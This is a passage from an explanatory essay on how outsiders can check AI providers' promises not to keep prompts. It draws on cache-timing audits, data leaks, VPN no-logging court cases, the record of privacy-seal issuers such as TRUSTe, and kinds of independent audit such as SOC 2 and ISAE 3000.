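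Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. Seven of them shared a cache among all users of at least one model: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. The eighth, Anthropic, shared its cache only within an organisation, as did OpenAI for its chat model GPT-4o mini. Both companies had documented this, so the audit confirmed their statements from outside. For the chat models, each test cost $1.69 to $8.44, even in the version that used 25 earlier requests.

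The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out. Few outside checks of AI providers have so clearly led the companies to change what they do. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that providers have since limited sharing to within a single account.

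A positive result is still weak evidence about whether a provider keeps most promises to delete prompts. It shows that data derived from a prompt remained after the reply, usually for a short time, but not that the provider kept readable text. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow this kind of caching under ZDR, so a ZDR customer who detected it wouldn't have shown that either company broke its agreement.

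A negative result is even less informative. DeepSeek had a documented cache, and its replies reported how many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) had come from it. Gu and colleagues could see from those counts that their prompts were hitting the cache, yet they found no significant difference in their timing test. A timing test also can't detect a copy of a prompt in an ordinary log file, because that copy doesn't speed up anything.

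### Why a clean cache test can mislead

Later studies used the token counts as well as timing. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025, both directly and through the gateway OpenRouter. With direct access, he found no sharing between accounts at any of the three. Fireworks had shared its cache among all users in the earlier audit, though on a different model. Through OpenRouter's default mode, sharing appeared at all three:

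| Provider | Sharing between accounts, direct | Sharing between OpenRouter customers | Did timing alone detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | None found | Yes, in every test that reported a count | No |
| Fireworks | None found | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | None found | In 4.8% of requests | No |

OpenRouter normally sends its customers' requests under its own account, so the provider treats them all as one customer. When Fahey's test accounts supplied their own provider keys, he no longer found any sharing. The providers had kept their promise to separate customers, but this didn't separate the OpenRouter customers who shared its account. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but didn't respond after he sent an invitation.

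The sharing was still there the following summer. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 closed models that were among the most used on OpenRouter between 26 July and 1 August. For 12 of them, one account could detect what another had sent. Gateways such as OpenRouter may find sharing hard to avoid if they rely on separate provider accounts. Anthropic, for example, separates caches by workspace on its own platform but allows an organisation only 100 workspaces, while OpenRouter reports 10 million users.

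The other 16 models are more instructive for anyone hoping to show that a provider keeps nothing. Only one gave a clear negative, and only on the route the researchers tested. Eleven were inconclusive and four were not tested. If the second account's reply reported no cached tokens, that could mean the provider kept the accounts apart, but it could also mean that the provider never cached the prompt, the entry had expired, or the second request took a different route. Sun and colleagues therefore counted this result as evidence of separation only if the first account could still get a cache hit on its own prompt.

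Researchers have not settled how much an outsider can learn from a shared cache. Gu and colleagues couldn't recover the text of other users' prompts. On one production route, Sun and colleagues recovered a sequence of eight words they had planted in a second account of their own, but they knew each word was one of four options. Recovering a stranger's unknown text would be much harder, though the result does weaken the case that shared caches are harmless.

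Better privacy protection could also make these tests useless. Isonomy, the system Sun and Xiao built, keeps one cache for everyone but delays replies so that a customer can't tell when another customer's prompt has sped up their own. It also removes those cache hits from the customer's usage counts and bill. In tests on up to eight model servers, any remaining timing difference was within measurement noise. A provider that adopted Isonomy would protect its customers from one another, but outside tests would no longer detect the shared cache.

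### When records turn up by accident

Outsiders sometimes see the stored records directly. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz examined DeepSeek's internet-facing systems and within minutes found a database that required no password. It held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, which included users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Fortune (2025) also reported the finding. Wiz told DeepSeek, which quickly secured the database.

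This is much stronger evidence than a fast reply or a company's letter. The plain-text chats in the log prove that DeepSeek recorded what its users wrote, but they don't show how long DeepSeek keeps chats. The entries might have started on 6 January because the company deleted older ones, or because it set up that log then. Wiz says it only listed the database's contents, to stay within ethical limits, so it didn't establish whether anyone had read the chats or whether DeepSeek held other copies.

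A larger exposure in October 2026 involved 302.ai, a company that resells access to other companies' AI models. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million of 302.ai's files in open cloud storage, including more than 144,000 AI chat logs containing personal information. Nobody has confirmed that criminals accessed the files. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that they included business documents. The chats would have been on 302.ai's storage even if every model company behind it had deleted its prompts on time.

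Exposures like these, and the log leaks that have contradicted some VPN companies' no-logging claims, happen only when a company stores data and fails to protect it. They are therefore poor evidence of which companies store the most. A provider with good security could keep every prompt for years without outsiders discovering them.

The timing audit included DeepSeek among its 17 providers a few months before Wiz found DeepSeek's database. The audit found nothing in DeepSeek's response times, and timing tests can't detect a log of chats. Outside checks can catch some retention, but they can't show that a provider retains nothing. A provider that kept every prompt in a locked database and left the prompts out of its answers to access requests could pass every outside check.

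## How VPN companies' no-logging claims held up

Police and courts can sometimes obtain records that no outside test would find. Virtual private network (VPN) companies promised to keep no logs long before AI providers made similar promises, and investigators have often asked the VPN companies for logs anyway.

A VPN sends a customer's internet traffic through the VPN company's server over an encrypted connection, as International Business Times' *PureVPN Provided A User's Data To The FBI In Stalking Case* explains. The customer's internet provider sees only a connection to the VPN. Websites receive the server's IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, instead of the customer's. The VPN company can see both the customer's IP address and the websites they visit. Its promise not to log them resembles an AI provider's promise of zero data retention (ZDR), because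 the customer can't inspect the server.

### Activity logs and connection logs

An *activity log* records what a customer did online, such as which sites they visited. A *connection log* records when the customer connected, from which address, through which server, and sometimes how much data they used. For an AI provider, the nearest equivalents are the text of a prompt and its metadata.

A connection log can identify someone even if it doesn't record what they did online. In an example from the news site TorrentFreak, Google's records show that somebody sent an email at 10:22 from a VPN company's IP address, but not who it was. If the VPN company recorded which customer was using that address at 10:22, and the customer's home IP address, the two sets of records together identify the sender. For this reason, TorrentFreak's yearly survey of VPN companies begins by asking whether they keep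 any logs that could match an IP address and a time to a user. A company that truthfully claims to keep no activity logs could still have to answer yes.

### Claims that records contradicted

HideMyAss, a British service, said little about logs, but it promised on its home page that its free web service let visitors surf "anonymously online in complete privacy" (quoted in TechPowerUp, 2011). In September 2011, American prosecutors charged Cody Kretsinger with helping to break into Sony Pictures' website. They alleged that he had used HideMyAss to cover his tracks and had then wiped his hard drive (The Register, *Three more charged in Anonymous hack spree probe*, 2011). iTnews' *HideMyAss defends hacker sell-out* reports that a British judge, at the FBI's request, had ordered the company to release its logs on him. He later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison (U.S.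 Attorney's Office, *Member Of LulzSec Hacking Group Sentenced To Over Year In Federal Prison*).

HideMyAss openly defended its logging. Threatpost's *British VPN Service Defends Role in Lulzsec Bust* reports that it kept logs for 30 days, which the company said recorded when customers connected and disconnected but not the sites they visited. Readers of Slashdot's *HideMyAss.com Doesn't Hide Logs From the FBI* (2011) quoted the company's explanation that without such records it couldn't find customers who sent spam or committed fraud, and the firms that supplied its servers might cancel their contracts. The company also asked how a rival that claimed to log nothing could catch an abusive customer, a fair question that also applies to AI providers that promise both privacy and monitoring. Eric King of the campaign group Privacy International replied that nothing the company claimed matched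 reality. But the company's promise of "complete privacy" didn't specify what it would record, so it's hard to name a log that would have broken it.

PureVPN, based in Hong Kong, was more specific. In 2017 its privacy policy included the sentence "We Do Not monitor user activity nor do we keep any logs" (The Next Web, 2017). The same policy contradicted this by disclosing that the company's servers automatically recorded the time of each connection and the amount of data used (TorrentFreak, 2017).

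That October the FBI arrested a Massachusetts man on suspicion of stalking a former roommate online. In a sworn statement, *Criminal Complaint* (Williams, 2017), the agent in charge wrote that PureVPN had linked a single customer to two originating IP addresses, one at the suspect's home and the other at the software company where he worked. Many people took this as proof that PureVPN had been storing logs, and Techdirt generalized to the whole industry in *Cyberstalking Case Highlights How VPN Provider Claims About Not Keeping Logs Are Often False*.

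The emptywheel post *PureVPN Doesn’t Need to Keep Logs Given How Many Google Keeps* argues that the affidavit doesn't show whether PureVPN's information came from old logs or from live collection. The man was the obvious suspect from the start, so investigators could have obtained his Google and Facebook records early on. Those records would have contained the IP addresses he used, including ones belonging to VPN companies. The FBI could then have obtained an order for PureVPN to record his future connections. Williams gives dates for almost everything else in the affidavit, but not for the information from PureVPN. The post doesn't claim that the FBI did collect it live.

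PureVPN's own replies supplied much of what the affidavit left out. A spokesperson told International Business Times that the company had "information on IP and Time Stamps" from the start of each customer's session. In a longer statement, the company described how investigators could ask a VPN provider to compare Google's records with its own network logs. This sounds like routine connection logging. PureVPN insisted that it had not breached its privacy policy because it had recorded no browsing. But the policy passage TorrentFreak found mentions times and data volumes, not customers' IP addresses, which tied the account to the suspect.

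It is unclear whether PureVPN also kept anything closer to a log of customers' activity. Williams wrote that its records showed someone opening two email accounts from one IP address, which belonged to a different VPN company. Taken literally, this would mean PureVPN recorded what the customer did. TorrentFreak thought it more likely that the suspect had connected to PureVPN through the other company's service, and that PureVPN had logged only where the connection came from. In 2019, PureVPN told TorrentFreak that an outside firm had since tested the no-logging policy it introduced after the case.

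A few months before his arrest, the suspect had replied to an IPVanish advertisement on Twitter promising a "strict zero log policy". He said that no such VPN existed. IPVanish had handed over a customer's records the year before. TorrentFreak's *IPVanish “No-Logging” VPN Led Homeland Security to Comcast User* describes that case from the court papers. On 4 May 2016, an American agent investigating child abuse was watching an online chat channel. He traced another suspect's IP address to Highwinds, which then owned IPVanish, and served the company with a summons. Highwinds replied on 26 May that it did not log any usage information and therefore had nothing on that address. When the agent contacted the company again, it suggested that he send a second summons asking for more detail. He sent one on 9 June, and twelve days later Highwinds gave him the customer's name, email address, subscription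 details and home IP address, as well as the times the customer had joined and left the chat network.

Those last records reveal more than anything PureVPN admitted to keeping, because they show which service the customer was using. CyberInsider, a site that reviews privacy tools, compared IPVanish's privacy policy from shortly before and after these events. In both, the company said it "does not collect or log any traffic or use" of its VPN.

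The court papers became widely known only in 2018, when someone posted them on Reddit. By then StackPath owned IPVanish. StackPath's chief executive, Lance Crosby, said the company had found no logs or logging systems when it took over, and could "only surmise" that the authorities had ordered logging on that one occasion. The court papers mention no such order. The dates also fit his explanation poorly. According to TorrentFreak, the times Highwinds supplied matched the activity under investigation, which the agent had seen before he sent his first summons. Logging that began in response to the summons couldn't have captured that activity. If an earlier order or routine logging had captured it, Highwinds already had the records when it told the agent it had none.

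UFO VPN, a Hong Kong company that claimed 20 million users, promised not to track their "website browsing or connection activities". On 1 July 2020 the security researcher Bob Diachenko found one of its databases on the open internet with no password. Comparitech's *“Zero logs” VPN exposes millions of logs including user passwords* (2020) reports that the database held 894 gigabytes and was exposing more than 20 million log entries a day. The entries included plain-text passwords, connection times, and the IP addresses of customers' devices and of the servers they had used. UFO VPN secured the database two weeks later and said that the data was anonymous and used only to analyse network performance.

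A second team, from the review site vpnMentor, had already settled this with a test. WeLiveSecurity (2020) reports that the researchers installed UFO VPN's app, connected to servers around the world and then found their own email address, IP address, device, and newly created username and password in the database. The researchers could recognise these details as their own, like the markers that Ibrahim and colleagues planted in prompts, so they could confirm for themselves where the entries came from.

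The server also held data from six other VPN brands that made similar promises and seem to have shared a developer, so a customer who left UFO VPN for Rabbit VPN could have ended up in the same database. Reports differ on how much browsing it recorded. Tom's Guide's *20 million VPN users have private data leaked online* lists browsing histories among the contents, while Comparitech saw web addresses that seemed to come from advertising inserted into free users' browsers. Five days after UFO VPN secured the data, a larger set appeared at another address, with entries from the previous day. In December 2025, UFO VPN asked WeLiveSecurity to add a note to its article saying that UFO VPN had "fully disabled VPN logging". WeLiveSecurity added the note and said it had not verified the claim.

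### Cases that supported a claim

Several VPN companies cite cases in which investigators sought records and got none. Highwinds' first reply to the summons is a reason to read these cases carefully, because if the agent had accepted that reply, IPVanish could have cited the investigation as proof that it kept no logs.

Private Internet Access, an American service, has the longest list of cases that tested its no-logging claim. In 2016 the FBI traced messages in a Florida bomb-threat case to its IP addresses and subpoenaed its parent company. According to the criminal complaint, part of which the blog PogoWasRight reproduces, the company could say only that the addresses were on the east coast of the United States. Private Internet Access calls this public proof that it logs nothing. The complaint shows only that the company produced no more than that in answer to one subpoena about one group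 of addresses. This is still some evidence for the claim, because a company that hides records from a federal investigation takes a serious legal risk.

The company's own lawyer, John Allan Arsenault, was more modest two years later when he testified at the trial of Ross Colby, whom prosecutors accused of breaking into the systems of a California newspaper publisher. Arsenault said that Private Internet Access did not log what its users did and kept only the email address they signed up with. He had searched for Colby under two email addresses supplied by the authorities and found nothing. According to Almanac Online, one of the publisher's own news sites, he told the court that this meant little because a customer could have signed up with another address. OpenAI ran into the same limit when it searched for one complainant's email address. The jury convicted Colby, according to the U.S.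 Attorney's Office. The FBI had found that someone used the internet connections at his home, at his father's house and at a café across the street to get into the publisher's email accounts.

Greek prosecutors charged Yegor Sak, the founder of the Canadian VPN company Windscribe, with illegal access to an information system after somebody used a Windscribe server in Finland to break into a server in Greece. A court dismissed the case in 2025, after almost two years. Tom's Guide's *Why Windscribe's court case proves how important VPN no-logging policies are* quotes Sak as saying that the outcome "unequivocally validated" the company's policy in a way no audit could. A record pointing to the real culprit would have helped Sak a great deal, so Windscribe's failure to produce one is good evidence that it had none about that connection. The dismissal itself is weaker evidence, because the court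 could clear Sak of the break-in without anyone examining what Windscribe's servers stored. The headline of Schneier on Security's *Windscribe Acquitted on Charges of Not Collecting Users' Data* (2025) is misleading on this point, since the charge was illegal access, not failing to collect data.

In December 2016, a police officer assassinated Andrei Karlov, the Russian ambassador to Turkey. Someone using ExpressVPN deleted the officer's Gmail and Facebook accounts. Comparitech reports that Turkish authorities, trying to identify that person, raided a data centre in January 2017 and confiscated an ExpressVPN server. According to CyberInsider, they got no user data from it.

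A seized disk is better evidence than a letter because an investigator can look for things the company never mentioned. But it only shows what was on one server on the day of the raid. If a company sent its logs to a central machine, the servers its customers used could have no logs on them, and UFO VPN's logs were in such a central database. Logs that the company deleted after a week would probably be gone too.

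CyberInsider also cites two servers that Dutch authorities seized from the VPN company Perfect Privacy. They ran entirely from working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. That protects customers, but it also means that an empty server can't show whether the company had been recording anything while the server was running.

On 18 April 2023, at least six Swedish police officers arrived at Mullvad's Gothenburg office with a warrant to seize computers containing customer data. Mullvad says its staff argued that no such data existed, so the police had no reason to expect to find any and a seizure would be illegal. The staff demonstrated how the service worked, and the officers consulted the prosecutor and left without taking anything. TechRadar's *Mullvad's no-log policy proven after police raid* (2023) overstates the result in its headline, because nobody searched the computers.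 The demonstration seems to have persuaded officers who had come prepared to take them, which is some evidence for Mullvad's claim, but the account is Mullvad's own. The company later asked for the signed warrant and the official record of the search, which it says Swedish law requires the police to draw up.

### Why these cases are a poor guide to the industry

Counting the cases on each side does not give a success rate for no-logging claims, because the cases are not a representative sample. Leaks expose only companies that fail to secure their data. Court cases reveal a broken promise only if a customer attracts a serious investigation, the company's records matter enough to appear in court papers, and somebody notices them there.

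Cases that support a no-logging claim usually become public because the company announces them, and review sites that earn money from VPN subscriptions repeat the news. Newman's *Turkish Investigation Proves ExpressVPN Doesn't Store Logs* appeared on vpnMentor beneath a notice that the site's rankings may take common ownership and sales commissions into account. That doesn't make the story false, but it helps explain why the title uses "proves" to describe investigators finding nothing on one server.

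News that a no-logging claim held up or failed can arrive late. Anyone who chose IPVanish in 2017 because of its zero-log policy had no practical way of knowing what Highwinds had done the year before. ExpressVPN's customers waited most of a year to hear about the Turkish server. UFO VPN's database was exposed for only a few days before Diachenko found it, but the length of the exposure doesn't show how long the company had been keeping such logs.

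By the time a case becomes public, the company may have a new owner. TechRadar's *IPVanish comes clean about no-logging accusations* put nine questions to StackPath, which answered eight. StackPath said that its due diligence and an independent audit before the purchase had found no stored logs, and that it first learned of the 2016 court papers from Reddit. The old executives and lawyers had left, and the remaining engineers knew nothing more about the case. A new owner can reasonably say that it shouldn't answer for its predecessor, but then customers can't credit it with a test that its predecessor passed. ExpressVPN, for example, joined the Kape Technologies group in 2021, four years after the raid in Turkey, according to its *Press Room*.

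The label "no logs" is no more precise now than it was in 2011. Tom's Guide uses it for companies that may still store a customer's email address, billing details and anonymous usage totals, and reserves "zero logs" for those that store nothing. Windscribe records how much data its customers use over 30 days to enforce the limit on its free plan. This kind of log is harmless for most purposes, but a customer would need to know about it to understand what the Greek case tested. Independent audits are now common among the large VPN companies, but auditors face the same problem of deciding which records count as logs.

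### Where AI providers differ

A VPN company doesn't need to read the traffic it carries, and often can't, because most websites encrypt it. The privacy question is therefore mainly about who connected to what. An AI provider's servers have to process the unencrypted text, though special hardware can keep staff from seeing it. A log kept in violation of the provider's promise may therefore contain a client's legal problem or a patient's symptoms, which a reader could understand without a second company's records.

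Many AI providers also say openly that they monitor usage. PureVPN was embarrassed by evidence that it had recorded customers' IP addresses because it had told them it kept no logs. Anthropic's agreements allow it to store a safety classifier's results for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), so evidence that it had done so would not be embarrassing.

Investigators may also have fewer chances to test an AI provider's promise than a VPN company's. Nearly all the VPN cases started with an IP address that a website, chat network or email service had recorded. The address led investigators to the VPN company, and they could check the company's answer against that outside record. AI agents that act on the internet may leave similar traces, but a chatbot's answer usually doesn't. If a customer drafts a threatening letter with a model and then copies it out, the letter contains no address that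 leads back to the provider.

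## What privacy seals checked and missed

Customers who can't inspect a company's servers may look for someone who already has. In the late 1990s, websites began displaying badges called privacy seals to show visitors that an outside organisation had reviewed how they handled personal data. The best-known issuer was TRUSTe, which started in California in 1997 as a nonprofit. A website applied, paid a yearly fee and displayed the badge if it met TRUSTe's written requirements. Visitors could click the badge to reach a page confirming that it was genuine. ClickZ's *Ben Edelman vs. TRUSTe* gives the 2006 fees as $649 for the smallest companies and up to $12,999 for the largest, plus a charge for each extra web address.

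### What the issuer looked at

TRUSTe mostly required disclosure. A site had to say what data it collected and how it used them, and certify its own practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) cites a report that TRUSTe at first required only that a site have a privacy policy.

Besides reading policies, TRUSTe later used scanning software, interviewed clients, collected documents, and manually tested websites and apps. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, lists these methods in its *Complaint* against TRUSTe. A scan of a web page can't show what happens on the client's servers, so a reviewer has to rely on the client's answers and documents for that.

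Gratis Internet, which offered people free iPods for signing up to promotions, had a TRUSTe seal. After users complained, TRUSTe investigated in 2004 and found nothing wrong, according to Edelman. New York's attorney general later accused Gratis of selling 7.2 million people's names, email addresses, home addresses and phone numbers, contrary to its privacy policy. Scanning a website can't detect such a sale. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo?* reports that the firm that bought the data paid a $1.1 million fine, while Gratis maintained its innocence.

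### ControlScan and the date stamp

ControlScan began selling privacy and security seals for websites in 2005. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010), it often gave its "Privacy Protected" seal to sites that had posted a privacy policy, without examining how the sites handled data. A site with no policy could get a "Privacy Reviewed" seal instead, even though that seal linked to a statement that ControlScan reviewed participants' privacy policies.

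Another seal went to sites that had failed a security scan. They could display it indefinitely, and ControlScan did not check whether they were fixing the problem. All five seals showed the current date, in most cases next to the word "verified". In many instances, ControlScan ran weekly scans of the sites with two of these seals and never rechecked the sites with the other three.

ControlScan settled without admitting a violation. It had to tell the websites to take its seals down, and its founder gave up $102,000. The FTC suspended a $750,000 judgment against ControlScan because the company couldn't pay.

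### TRUSTe's missed reviews

TRUSTe said it recertified every company with a seal each year, but the FTC alleged that it skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe (2014) acknowledged that it had missed reviews, but said they were all for customers with multi-year contracts and made up less than 10% of the reviews due in that period. Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC for failures in its privacy* (2014) quotes a blog post by the chief executive, Chris Babel, saying that over 90% of multi-year customers had two-year contracts, so most of them were still reviewed every other year.

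If Babel's account is right, TRUSTe did most of the reviews it promised. But visitors couldn't tell which sites it had reviewed recently. A company that began sharing data with advertisers soon after its review could have kept its seal for almost two years before the next one.

The FTC's other charge concerned how TRUSTe described itself. TRUSTe had required its customers' privacy policies to call it an independent nonprofit. After it became a for-profit company in July 2008, it kept recertifying sites that hadn't removed the statement, and some still had it in autumn 2013. *Partial Dissent of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen* (Ohlhausen, 2014) supports the charge about missed reviews but not this one. It argues that the statement was true when TRUSTe supplied it and that TRUSTe had asked customers to update it. Even on Ohlhausen's account, TRUSTe renewed the seals of some sites knowing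 that their policies contained a false statement about TRUSTe.

TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. It did not admit wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*. Consumer groups challenged the proposed settlement, but the FTC approved it unanimously in March 2015. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which runs until at least 2035, forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting how or how often it reviews companies. It also required ten years of sworn reports on TRUSTe's certification of children's websites. But it sets no general standard for how thorough a review must be, so a superficial review would comply if TRUSTe described it honestly.

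In 2017 New York's attorney general faulted reviews that TRUSTe did carry out. The office found that TRUSTe had scanned customers' websites for trackers that federal law bans from children's sites, but had often left out most or all of the children's pages. When TRUSTe did find trackers, it accepted its customers' word that they were legal, according to the announcement, which the Madison County Courier reprinted as *Failures Left Visitors To Popular Children’s Websites Vulnerable To Illegal Tracking Technology*. TRUSTe paid $100,000 and agreed to scan a substantial portion of each children's site and to judge the trackers itself.

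The investigation had begun with Roblox and Hasbro, two companies that TRUSTe had certified. In IAPP's *New York AG settles with TRUSTe over COPPA safe harbor program*, TRUSTe's general counsel, Hilary Wandall, said that both companies had given incomplete accounts of the tracking on their sites, and that TRUSTe's scans were not yet a formal process.

### Why weak screening attracts the wrong firms

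*Adverse selection* can occur when one side of a market knows something the other side can't see. For example, people who expect to live long are keener to buy an annuity, which is bad for the company that has to pay them for life. Privacy seals can have a similar problem. A dishonest website has a lot to gain from looking honest, and it can buy the same seal as everyone else if the issuer rarely rejects anyone. Edelman adds in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that issuers have little reason to be strict if they earn a fee for each certification and nothing for a rejection.

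To test this, Edelman looked up which sites had seals among about half a million that a large American internet provider listed as some of the most popular. He measured the sites' behavior separately, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

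Edelman compared TRUSTe's seal with a stricter one from BBBOnLine, which belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a network of business associations that handles consumer complaints:

| Group | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

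It follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, that a seal should make a visitor more confident only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

A seal is a good sign only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. TRUSTe's seal was more common among untrustworthy sites, with 0.38% of them having it, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones. A site picked at random from the list had a 97.5% chance of being trustworthy. For a site with a TRUSTe seal, the chance was 94.6%, so the seal was a slight warning sign even though most certified sites were trustworthy.

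The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. The estimated effect was smaller, but still present, among sites with downloads or email sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's seal kept its value despite meaning so little because reputable early members gave it a good name, which worse sites could exploit while the public was slow to notice. Old membership lists fit this explanation. Of the 1,467 sites on TRUSTe's list in January 2000, 1.8% had a bad rating, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 sites on the January 2006 list. However, he had only current ratings, so he had to assume that each site had always behaved the same way.

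### Objections to Edelman's measure

TRUSTe (2006) replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Edelman's results show that the seal was a poor guide to whether a site would send junk mail or install spyware, and he argued that most users expected a privacy certification to cover such things. The results don't show that certified sites broke their privacy policies, because, as Edelman acknowledged, a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules.

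Critics also pointed out that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he had disclosed. Of the critics ClickZ quoted, one worked for an organisation that had served on two TRUSTe advisory boards, and another's firm had consulted for TRUSTe.

TRUSTe also said that FunWebProducts, one of the four bad sites Edelman singled out, was on its public membership list by mistake and had never had a seal. Edelman found six other nearly identical sites on the list. Even if all seven were among his 50 untrustworthy sites and TRUSTe had certified none of them, the share of untrustworthy sites would fall only to about 4.7%. The mistake is also a problem for anyone who checks a badge against the issuer's list, since some of these sites stayed on it for 17 months or more.

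Studies that looked at privacy more directly disagree with each other. Edelman cites LaRose and Rifon, who compared 200 sites in 2002 and found that the privacy policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection. But a 2006 draft of Edelman's paper also cites a study of 34 well-known sites, which found that certifications tended to deliver what they promised. Both results could be right if well-known companies behave well with or without a seal.

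More recent evidence comes from *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (2018), which ran thousands of children's apps and recorded what data they accessed and where they sent it. Serge Egelman, who worked on the study, has said that certified apps were just as likely as others to violate the children's privacy law. The main objection to SiteAdvisor doesn't apply here, because the tests looked at the kind of conduct the certification was supposed to cover. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Safe Harbors Work for Children's Online Privacy Protection* objects that Egelman founded a company that sells such scans and has no official authority to judge whether an app complies.

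### The stricter seal

BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. It also had about three dozen rules on privacy policies and site practices. Like TRUSTe, it charged the sites it certified, so a fee doesn't by itself make a seal worthless.

But the evidence that its seal identified better sites is weak. Three of its 287 sites had a bad rating, compared with about seven expected at the ordinary rate, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Edelman's estimates for this seal weren't statistically significant either.

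Strict reviews were also slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and reported only 631 certificates in total. It had closed its privacy programme to new applicants by the time Edelman's paper came out in 2009.

### Questions to ask about an AI provider's badge

TRUSTe's successor, TrustArc, now sells TRUSTe Responsible AI Certification. TrustArc's *Responsible AI* lists what buyers receive, including a report on where they fall short and, once they qualify, a seal, a letter of attestation and an annual review. In August 2025 the software company Treasure Data advertised its certification as "strong third-party validation" of its processes. Before relying on such a badge, a customer should ask what the reviewer examined. To support a promise of zero data retention, the review would have to cover the product the customer uses and the servers, logs and backups behind it. Even a thorough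 review of policies and staff training might not show whether the provider stores prompts.

A seal is better evidence if the reviewer chose which systems to test and ran the tests than if the reviewer only assessed the provider's answers to a questionnaire. The date someone last examined the systems matters more than the date on the badge, which may be much later. AI providers change their software often, so it's also worth asking which changes would trigger a new review.

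The provider usually pays for a privacy seal, as it does for a SOC 2 report, so asking what the issuer stands to lose if it's wrong is more useful than asking who paid. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability in its terms for the sites it listed.

Finally, the customer should ask what would make the issuer withdraw the badge and how often it has done so. Edelman found that TRUSTe had reported only two revocations in ten years, and that it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without concluding that any required a member to change its practices. TRUSTe countered that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public removal of Gratis. Few withdrawals could mean that strict rules keep bad companies from applying, or that the issuer isn't looking for violations. To tell which, a customer would need to know how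 many applicants the issuer rejects and how many violations its own tests find.

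## What an independent audit establishes, and how to read one

An auditor can examine things that a seal issuer's web scan and a customer's timing test can't, such as server settings, the program that deletes old files and the list of employees who can open a database. If a provider kept every prompt in a locked database, an auditor might be the first outsider with a real chance of finding it. But companies use the word "audited" for very different reviews, and some don't examine what the company stores.

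### The main kinds of review

American business customers usually ask for a SOC 2 report. To produce one, an independent accounting firm follows rules written by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, and examines a company's *controls*, the settings and procedures meant to ensure a particular result. A control might be a program that deletes prompts after 30 days or a rule that two people must approve a software change. An examination can cover five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. According to Tevora, a consultancy, security is the foundation, and companies add the others depending on their services and what they have promised customers.

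Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2* explains that a Type 1 report covers how a company designed its controls, while a Type 2 report covers whether they operated effectively over a period. In a Type 1 report, an auditor could conclude that the design of a deletion program on one day in March was suitable for deleting prompts after 30 days. In a Type 2 report, the auditor could conclude that the program deleted prompts on that schedule over the next six months. A provider has to keep its deletion promise every day, and only a Type 2 report gives evidence of whether it did.

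VPN companies more often use ISAE 3000, an international standard for giving assurance on almost anything except a company's accounts. It suits them because the auditor can examine the no-logging claim itself. Deloitte, for example, has examined NordVPN's no-logs policy under this standard several times. The standard allows two levels of confidence. With *reasonable assurance*, the auditor states an opinion that the company's claim is correct in all material respects. With *limited assurance*, which takes less work, the auditor reports only that it found nothing to suggest the claim was wrong. ISAE 3000 doesn't specify what a no-logging company must do, so the company and its auditor need to agree on criteria, and a reader needs to see them.

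An ISO 27001 certificate covers a company's system for managing information security, meaning how it identifies risks, assigns responsibility, chooses controls and corrects mistakes. ISO 42001, published in 2023, does the same for AI. A certification body audits the system, usually issues a certificate for three years, and carries out shorter audits during that period. The certificate is good evidence that somebody at the company is responsible for deciding how long to keep data, but it doesn't show how long the company actually kept it.

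In a technical security review, specialists read a company's code, inspect its machines or try to break into them. This is often the most direct way to look for logs. But the results apply only to the machines and software version examined, and the conclusions follow no standard form. One firm may write "we found no logging" after a month with full access, and another may write the same after two days with a limited account.

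Accountants describe the stronger of their two levels of assurance as high but not absolute, and they don't attach a probability to it. The AICPA also stresses, in a Journal of Accountancy podcast, that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. A company whose auditor found serious failures could still truthfully tell customers it has a SOC 2 report.

### Reading a report in order

The auditor's opinion in a SOC 2 report is about management's statement, so a reader should begin there. In that statement, the company describes its system and asserts that its controls meet the criteria. If the description doesn't mention zero data retention (ZDR), a clean opinion provides no assurance about ZDR.

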